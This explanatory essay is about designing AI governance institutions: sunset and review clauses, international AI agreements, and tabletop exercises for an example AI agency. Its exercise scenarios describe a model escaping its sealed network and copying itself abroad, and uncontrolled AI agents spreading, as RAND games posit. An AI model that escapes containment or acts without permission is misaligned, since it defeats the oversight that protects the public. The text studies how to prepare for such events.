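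Ease of amendment was one of the features that most affected how long constitutions lasted. The researchers estimated how often each country's procedure would produce an amendment if the country were average in every other respect. They didn't rely on a count of actual amendments because turmoil might cause both amendments and replacement. Constitutions that were easy to amend by this measure had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for those that were hard to amend.

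Part of this difference may come from the definitions. The study counted a new text as a replacement only if its drafters had ignored the old amendment procedure, so a country with an easy procedure can rewrite nearly everything and still be counted as keeping its constitution. South Korea has done this several times. Such cases seem unusual, though. Across 92 features, amended constitutions were almost identical to their earlier versions, while replacements differed greatly from the texts they replaced.

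A more serious problem is that when a constitution is easy to amend, it can survive by losing the rule that mattered. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so that they could run again. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could not get his amendments through the legislature, so he replaced the constitution. Similarly, an AI agency that lasted fifty years by dropping every limit on its director would not be a success.

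Norway found a better compromise by spreading each amendment over two parliaments. Members must propose a change in one parliament and pass it by two thirds in a later one, after a general election, so the people who propose it can't be sure who will hold power when it takes effect. Parliament has still amended the 1814 constitution in 67 different years. The American procedure is much harder, and the US Constitution's age is poor evidence that others should copy that procedure. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) compare the US Constitution to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who smoked for most of her life and died at 122.

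The example agency rests on an ordinary statute, so the designers can't rely on a two-thirds rule to protect it. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law requiring two thirds of all members of the House of Commons to approve most early elections. In 2019 the government repeatedly failed to get two thirds, so Parliament set an election date through a new law, which needed only a simple majority. Only a constitution can reliably entrench a rule, and Germany's even bars any majority from changing a few principles.

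### Whether sunset clauses lead to real review

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. In American states, these clauses often cover whole agencies, and Baugus and Bose (2015) found that their terms are usually four to twelve years. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that the clauses also help bills pass. However, legislators may examine a bill less carefully if they expect to see it again.

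Legislatures often review expiring laws only briefly before renewing them. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) describes how Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11 with 16 sections set to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed the act several times after very little evaluation. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 went through Parliament in about four days. Members could vote every six months on whether to continue its temporary provisions, but they had to vote on all of them together.

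Legislatures sometimes let powers end, but a law can expire without careful review. In 2007 the Canadian House of Commons voted against renewing two police powers from the country's 2001 anti-terrorism law, although Parliament brought them back in 2013. In Israel, temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of all laws in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth, and most of those studied expired. But Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist*, doubts that these laws led to better regulation.

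In 2026, the United States showed how a power can outlive the law behind it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each target. In April, House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, so Congress extended the law to April 30 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Congress then added six more weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). On June 12, the law lapsed for the first time since 2008.

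The surveillance continued anyway because a court had approved another year of it in March, and the law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire, as *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains. Two Senate committee chairs had also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that by November some supporters wanted to revive the law through the annual defense bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it.

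The transition rules prevented the sudden gap Madison feared but weakened the deadline Jefferson wanted. Congress had months to negotiate while the agencies lost nothing. The law lapsed because its supporters and critics could not agree on terms, so the lapse is weak evidence of whether the program was worth keeping.

Research on American states suggests that reviews also become less effective with repetition. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, in which the economist Ryan Quandt summarizes a study with Tanner Jones, reports that output per person was about 27 percent higher within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. That effect seems far too large for reviews of state agencies, and it shrank when the researchers excluded poorly matched states. Their finding that the gains tapered off after about five years is easier to believe. Early reviews probably eliminated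 the weakest agencies, and the rest probably learned how to pass.

Quandt recommends requiring a vote for every renewal, with no automatic extensions. Molloy and colleagues would add an independent reviewer whose report goes to the legislature. Both changes make a routine renewal harder, but legislators could still vote without reading the report.

### How the EU changed its AI Act

The EU's AI Act has review dates but no expiry date. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The first large change came well before the 2029 report, through a separate law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

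Companies would have had to obey the rules for high-risk systems before the technical standards explaining how to comply were ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* dates the push for a delay to the autumn of 2025. The amending law moved the start for standalone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for those built into products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

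The law that changed the EU's timetable entered into force on July 27, only six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Companies that had spent money to be ready got little for it, and some may now expect the new dates to move as well.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were available, and no later than the new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. A conditional start would suit rules that depend on someone else's unfinished work, but it would also give companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. A latest date limits how much they can gain from delay.

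The EU was able to change these rules partly because they had not yet started to apply. Rules are harder to change once they take effect, because companies and officials adapt to them and acquire a stake in keeping them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) gives this as a reason to treat AI rules as experiments that governments monitor and revise. It is also dangerous to leave so much open that everything must be settled in a crisis, when people are frightened and whoever is strongest at the time can dictate terms.

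### A convention for an intelligence explosion

One way to avoid both dangers is to choose in advance when to reopen the rules. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched a plan for doing this at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI makes technology, including AI itself, advance extremely fast. The plan has four steps:

1. Experts agree on warning signs, such as AI test results, investment and economic growth. A panel decides when the signs mean that the explosion has begun.
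2. The United States, which has promised this beforehand, pauses frontier AI development for a month.
3. It holds a convention during that month. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not steal AI models, but the United States would probably have the final say.
4. The delegates draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers, such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

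The panel should wait until politicians can see what is coming and AI can help with the drafting, but it should act before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country.

Forethought acknowledges that the leading country may not want to pause, but argues that pausing could make other countries less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it. A one-month pause would also do little harm to its position if its lead is longer than a month. Forethought concedes that the plan might fail if the lead is shorter. The plan might also fail if the explosion took only days or weeks, unless countries had agreed to pause automatically, but Forethought thinks such speed is very unlikely.

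A reader replied that the plan doesn't cover what happens if the explosion never comes. Governments might wait for it and neglect dangers that build up gradually, or the panel might wrongly declare an explosion because AI had passed some test. The reader added that many leaders would see such a treaty as a waste of time, although some might promise more because they didn't expect to have to deliver.

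The risk of a false start is a serious objection, because Anthropic had great difficulty defining a similar threshold for its own models. A false alarm would waste a month and make the next pause harder to obtain. A month is also very short, since the Philadelphia convention took nearly four months to write one constitution. Forethought expects delegates to extend the pause if necessary and experts to do much of the preparation beforehand. That preparation may be the most valuable part of the plan, since it would be useful even if the panel never met.

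Forethought prefers to wait for better information and AI assistance, and considers writing basic rules on all these subjects now the best alternative. Governments could do both by passing minimal rules now and agreeing to reopen them at the convention.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers a scenario in which progress is so fast and concentrated that the first project to build AGI gains enough of an advantage for its governing board to become, in effect, a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility strengthens the case for having a coalition of democracies run the project under an explicitly temporary arrangement, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years. They hold these conclusions weakly and do not claim that such a project would be best overall.

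One precedent for an interim arrangement is Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Under its interim agreements of 1964, the American member began with 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member at 40 percent. The United States gave up its majority, but it had not gained the power to ignore the other members during those nine years. A project that controlled a superintelligent AI might gain that power, and it would still have the AI after its founding agreement expired. Members of an interim project would therefore need to divide control of the models and computers from the start.

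### What each side holds the day after

In 1946 a group of American officials and scientists faced a similar problem with the atomic bomb. Dean Acheson chaired the State Department committee, and David Lilienthal led its consultants. One of them, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the committee's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The group assumed that any agreement might collapse, and looked for one that would leave no country helpless if it did.

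The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It rejected a system in which countries ran their own plants and inspectors looked for cheating, because the same plant could serve power stations or bombs and inspectors would have had to guess at a government's intentions. Under the proposal, any country that mined uranium or operated such a plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave, so other governments would have a clear warning while there was still time to respond.

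The authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized the ones on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and could start their own weapons programs without falling far behind. The agreement would fail, but the country that broke it would gain little.

This balance would have existed only after the authority had built plants elsewhere. Until then, the United States would have kept its plants, its knowledge and, under the version it presented to the United Nations, its bombs. If the agreement had collapsed in its second year, the Soviet Union might have opened its territory to foreigners and still had no bomb. Because a plan can be very unfair halfway through even if it is fair once complete, designers need to ask what each side would hold at every stage.

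Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan in June 1946, added guaranteed punishment for violators and removed the great powers' veto over it. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up controls. It also objected to losing its veto and to foreign control of its industry. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Some historians blame Baruch's changes. Others think Stalin, who was already building a bomb, would have refused any version. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

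In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

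A company that left the Paris Call would keep its models, computers and staff, and would lose little more than other signers' alerts. The remaining signers would be about as safe as before they signed. The Call can therefore break down without much harm, but only because nobody gave up much by joining. Signers would also get little warning of a breakdown, because a company could quietly stop sending alerts and the others might assume it had had no incidents.

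A much stricter agreement would be more dangerous to leave. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the computing power used to train AI, restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and track AI chips to check that members comply.

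Such tracking could give a clear warning, since a government would have few innocent reasons to expel the inspectors. But the warning might be short. A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about six days. A far more powerful model would take longer to train, but a country with millions of chips could offset much of the extra time.

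A country that left the agreement would keep the chips on its territory and its researchers' knowledge. If most of the chips were in one country, the others would start far behind. Members could spread monitored data centers among themselves, as in the 1946 plan, or keep part of the equipment dismantled so that restarting would take months. Either option would require the United States, which has most of the large AI data centers, to give up a lead. As in 1946, its rivals would also want to know what they would have if the agreement collapsed partway through.

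AI is harder to control than uranium because trained models can be copied. A government that seizes a uranium plant gains only that plant, but one that has secretly kept a trained model can run it wherever it has enough chips. No arrangement of data centers would offset that advantage, so an agreement would also have to cover models that existed before it took effect.

### Review, expiry and exit clauses for the example agency

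The designers can begin by deciding what should happen to each part of the statute if the legislature does nothing.

| Provision | Review | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, incident reports, and the power to delay or block a model | Every two years | It continues |
| Technical definitions | Every six months, by the agency | The latest version continues |
| The 60-day extension for unfinished tests | Every four years | It expires |
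| The emergency clause | Every two years and after each use | It continues, but each emergency still ends after seven days |

The agency's basic powers should not expire, because if they did, developers could escape regulation by blocking one renewal vote. The extension can expire more safely, since the director could still delay a model for 90 days without it. The emergency clause should stay because it bans using other laws for the same purpose, and that ban would lapse with it.

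The remaining clauses cover how reviews work and what happens if the agency, or an agreement it takes part in, comes to an end:

1. The national audit office appoints an independent reviewer, who reports three months before each vote. The report lists every use of each power, the companies affected, the tests that ran late and the dangers the agency missed.
2. Legislators vote on the 60-day extension separately from the budget and every other bill. They may prolong it without a full review only once, for 60 days.
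3. A change that loosens a limit on the director or the head of government takes effect after the next general election. One that tightens a limit takes effect at once.
4. If the legislature abolishes the agency, its orders last until their own end dates or for 180 days, whichever is shorter. The audit office takes over its records and receives incident reports until a successor exists.
5. Before the country joins an AI agreement, and every year afterwards, the agency estimates what each party would hold the day after leaving and how soon it could build a prohibited model. It publishes as much of this as security allows.
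6. The country gives six months' notice before leaving an agreement and admits inspectors until the last day. If another party leaves or shuts inspectors out, the government may suspend its own matching duties at once.

The sixth clause is a compromise. A right to suspend duties at once protects a country from a partner that cheats, but a government that wanted to leave could use a minor dispute as an excuse to suspend its own duties. The agreement should therefore list the acts that justify suspension, such as expelling inspectors or moving chips out of a monitored site.

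The 180-day limit in the fourth clause gives legislators time to replace the agency but stops its orders from continuing indefinitely, as the surveillance orders might if a court could keep renewing them. The clause mainly protects the public from careless abolition, in which nobody remembers the dangerous models the agency was holding back. A majority that wanted those models released could repeal the clause in the same bill. The audit office should therefore receive copies of the agency's records every month from the first year, so that the evidence survives if the clause is repealed.

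## Testing the design with exercises

The example agency's statute now creates a deputy and includes an emergency clause, waiting periods, and instructions for abolishing the agency. Its drafters wrote these parts to address different failures, so some of them may not work together. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to check. People take the roles of officials and work through an invented crisis, using the rules as written.

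### Running an exercise on an institution

Many emergency exercises test whether staff know the plan. An exercise on an institution tests the plan itself, so if competent players can't tell who is in charge, the designers have learned something. The main steps are:

1. Choose one failure from the list, such as the director's absence, and write a crisis in which it matters.
2. Give each player a card listing the legal powers of his or her office. A lawyer with a copy of the statute acts as referee and stops anyone who uses a power the text does not grant.
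3. Give each player only the facts that the office would have at that moment, including some that are late or wrong.
4. Record every decision that someone needed to make but nobody was authorized to make, and every decision that two people both claimed.
5. Before anyone leaves, assign each repair to one named person, with a date.

The referee matters because people in a friendly room tend to cooperate. A player will offer to phone the minister and fix the problem, which hides the gap in the design. The referee should ask what happens if the minister refuses.

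*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game that ten to sixteen people play without preparing. A facilitator leads them through two turns, and a notetaker records the discussion. Because the game is short, researchers can repeat the same scenario with different people.

### Two hours with the example agency

The designers might invite twelve players: the deputy director, the chief engineer, the agency's lawyer, the head of government and a chief of staff, two people from a developer, one from a cloud provider, a judge, two legislators from opposing parties, and a hospital manager.

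| Minutes | Events | What the notetaker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Players read their cards. The director is in a coma | Who believes they are in charge |
| 15–50 | Two hospitals lose their computers. The developer knows that a model left its sealed network overnight. The cloud provider has noticed a strange new customer. The head of government cannot be reached | Who tells whom, and who can order the cloud provider to act |
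| 50–85 | Twenty hours later, copies turn up at a foreign provider. The head of government will declare an emergency only if the order also names a model from a company whose owner backs the opposition | Who can refuse, and what happens to the first order |
| 85–120 | Play stops. The notetaker reads out the decisions nobody could make | Who will repair each gap, and by when |

Just reading the emergency clause with this scenario in mind reveals gaps. The clause lets the director act alone for 24 hours but does not specify whether the deputy can use that power. Any extension needs the head of government's signature, so the head of government can demand something in return. The agency also has no power over a foreign provider.

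| Gap | Possible repair | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy may lack emergency powers | Name the deputy in the clause, and say who decides that the director is unable to serve | The agency's chief lawyer | 30 days |
| The head of government can bargain over the signature | Let a judge extend the director's order for three days | The chair of the oversight committee | 90 days |
| Copies are running abroad | Agree on a shutdown procedure with the countries that host the most data centers | The deputy director | Six months |

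A real list would give people's names as well as their titles. The second repair also needs its own exercise, because it gives a judge part of a decision that the designers had wanted an elected leader to make.

### Pandemic exercises and the pandemic

Two exercises on pandemic influenza are an unusually good check on the method because COVID-19 arrived soon after them. Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 people from the UK's governments and health services, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. They mostly worked from their usual desks for three days, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

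The report on the exercise concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organizations that no longer existed. Participants considered rationing hospital care according to who was likely to benefit, but the country had not settled who would make that decision or what would trigger it. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of key decisions, such as releasing a stockpile of antiviral drugs. Local officials doubted that social care could cope with the patients that hospitals planned to send there.

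That last warning proved important in the spring of 2020, when English hospitals discharged some 25,000 patients, many of them untested, to care homes in about a month. The High Court later ruled the discharge policy unlawful because ministers had not considered the risk from infected people without symptoms.

Cygnus could not have shown how poorly prepared Britain was to stop a virus from spreading. The government told Parliament in October 2020 that it had not designed the exercise to consider that question or any disease other than influenza (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The scenario started in week seven, so it assumed widespread illness, as the influenza plan did.

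In *Annex A*, the UK government says it accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on them. Officials clearly used one repair, their draft pandemic influenza bill, which they adapted into the Coronavirus Act in 2020. Other repairs are harder to trace. An official analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matched the lessons to two pandemic programs and to organizations' "business-as-usual" work, where a lesson can easily get lost. The Inquiry also heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local government (Peters, in *Lloyd*).

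The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies and several states and hospitals responded to a simulated influenza that tourists had carried out of China, according to HuffPost. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. States had trouble requesting federal resources because there was no standard, well-understood process, according to the final report, as quoted in the article *Crimson Contagion*. A draft of the report also described widespread confusion among federal officials, according to Government Technology.

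Much the same happened in 2020. States bid against one another for masks and ventilators, and in March the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA, the disaster agency. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. It had little time to act, since the exercise ended only five months before the first confirmed American case. The participants may still have benefited, as many of the Connecticut health officials who took part went on to lead the state's response.

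The exercise was much less useful as a forecast. Its figure of 586,000 American deaths matched the COVID-19 toll in the spring of 2021 only by coincidence, because the virus was different and the toll later exceeded a million.

### Britain's later exercise and its capabilities assessment

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry tried to make governments act on the findings of exercises. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a public report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, an action plan that lists who will take each step. They also call for all reports and plans to be kept in one online archive.

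Britain's next large exercise, Pegasus, corrected the main fault in Cygnus. It used an invented enterovirus instead of influenza, and its three days in September and October 2025 covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the harm (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Early findings shaped a new strategy in March 2026. But according to the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the full report is not due until winter 2026, more than a year after the third day. The government could argue that the exercise has not finished, because it planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026, but accepting that argument would let any government postpone an awkward report by adding a phase.

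An exercise may not show whether the testing teams exist, even if it shows that nobody knows who sends them. Britain assesses its capabilities separately. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which compared the government's preparedness in 23 response capabilities with its worst-case planning assumptions. For the first time, the government set up a dedicated function to red-team the assessment by looking for errors and weak assumptions as an opponent would.

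Red-teaming is a sensible addition because departments have reasons to overrate their own readiness. The government says it is addressing the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot judge what difference the red team made. The assessment may also be the only way Britain currently plans for a sudden AI crisis, because the national risk register treats AI as a slow-building risk. Mengesha and colleagues, who ran the pilot on AI response capabilities, point out that no British body is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require.

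### Rehearsing a disputed election

In June 2020 the Transition Integrity Project, founded by the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman, brought together more than 100 former officials, campaign veterans and other experts to simulate the coming US presidential election. They played four scenarios: an unclear result, a clear win for Joe Biden, a clear win for Donald Trump in the Electoral College, and a narrow win for Biden. Only the clear Biden win avoided a serious crisis. The project predicted in its report that Trump would probably contest the result by legal and extralegal means.

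Trump did so, and on January 6, 2021 his supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. The exercise had also exposed a weak point in the law on that count. When Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote in the game, the Democrat John Podesta, playing Biden, refused to concede and got two governors to send rival electors to Congress. In reality, Trump's supporters signed rival certificates in seven states. Congress tightened the law in December 2022, but the attack on the Capitol was a far stronger reason than the exercise.

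The choice of players limited what the project could show. Many of the Republican players, such as Bill Kristol and Michael Steele, opposed Trump, so they may have played his side the way they feared it would behave. Some of Trump's supporters also cited Podesta's moves in the exercise as evidence that Democrats were planning a coup.

### Games about advanced AI

RAND has run hundreds of games on advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In 2025, four groups played senior US national security officials in the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Players wanted to treat the attack as an act of war if China was behind it, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system was acting on its own. They thought it would be very hard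 to do both.

In the second turn, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and spreading worldwide. They wanted to shut down infected systems, but did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down selectively.

This exposes another fault in the example agency's emergency clause, which applies only if an AI system is causing the harm or soon will. So the agency could not have used it in the first turn, when quick action would have helped most. The designers could allow a 24-hour order on reasonable suspicion, limited to isolating suspect systems and preserving evidence. RAND's players thought isolating suspect data centers was worthwhile no matter who was responsible.

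*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on games with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 players acted as a cabinet while criminals carried out cyberattacks using FlowGPT, an invented model. The players' government had funded the model. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its leverage.

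Other RAND games have covered different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, in which the 119 players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. The latest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games about economic disruption.

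Intelligence Rising is a longer game about a race to build very powerful AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, choosing their moves without knowing what the others will do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Theft of AI models or technical secrets was among the most common events. In almost every game, the facilitator offered teams the choice to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. No team ever did, though some had paused development at an earlier stage.

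That result is a warning about competitive pressure, but it is weak evidence of what companies will do, because players lose nothing real if the world ends and some may want to see what happens. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a real company may sometimes wait, at least before training. The designers also built the game around large companies, so it did not reflect the importance of startups such as OpenAI. But they deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, and the faster pace proved more accurate.

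### Who plays and who writes the scenario

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' moves, and wrote up the lessons. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Their players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing China. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. In the four Robot Insurgency games, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one group included only one official.

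For the example agency, the hardest role to cast is a head of government who wants to misuse the agency. The player should know the law and want to win, like the capable opponent the Thuringia Project imagined. Real legislators should play the legislators, since they would have to vote on an emergency by its seventh day. Some will take part if invited. In July 2026, members of the US House played through simulated Chinese cyberattacks in an exercise hosted by the think tank CSIS (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

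Scenario writers usually choose the failure that worries them most. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have rehearsed how the public and Washington might turn on them after an AI catastrophe, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios. This is reasonable for a company to rehearse, but it tests the company's survival more than the public's safety. The agency could therefore ask a company, an opposition legislator and a civil liberties group to write one scenario each.

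### Evidence that an exercise helped

The record suggests that exercises are good at revealing confusion over authority, because it appears as soon as two players claim the same decision or nobody does. They are poor at predicting events, which depend on the scenario and on how people behave when the stakes are real. A smooth exercise proves little, since its writer may have made it too easy. Cygnus found Britain unprepared, yet during the exercise health officials were issuing practice messages saying that the country was well prepared.

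Completed repairs are the minimum evidence of improvement. After the deadlines pass, someone outside the agency should check whether the clause has changed and whether the foreign governments have signed the shutdown procedure. The designers can then run a new scenario with the same gap but different players, because the first group would remember the answer. If the first group needed 50 minutes to find someone who could lawfully sign an order and the second needs five, the repair has probably worked. For a harder test, the designers could call the deputy unannounced at three in the morning.

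A government with many local offices could learn more by randomly choosing which offices hold the exercise first, then giving every office the same surprise drill before the rest hold theirs. It could then compare the offices that had done the exercise with those that had not. Such a comparison would have been possible with Cygnus, which included only eight of England's 38 local emergency partnerships.

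The best evidence of whether an exercise helped comes from real incidents. Britain's draft pandemic bill shows that an exercise can produce something officials use in a crisis, though not that the resulting law was good. An AI agency may not have to wait for a disaster to get this evidence. Each time a developer reports that a model has acted on a computer without permission, the agency can compare its log of who knew, who decided and who signed with the rules it fixed after the last exercise.
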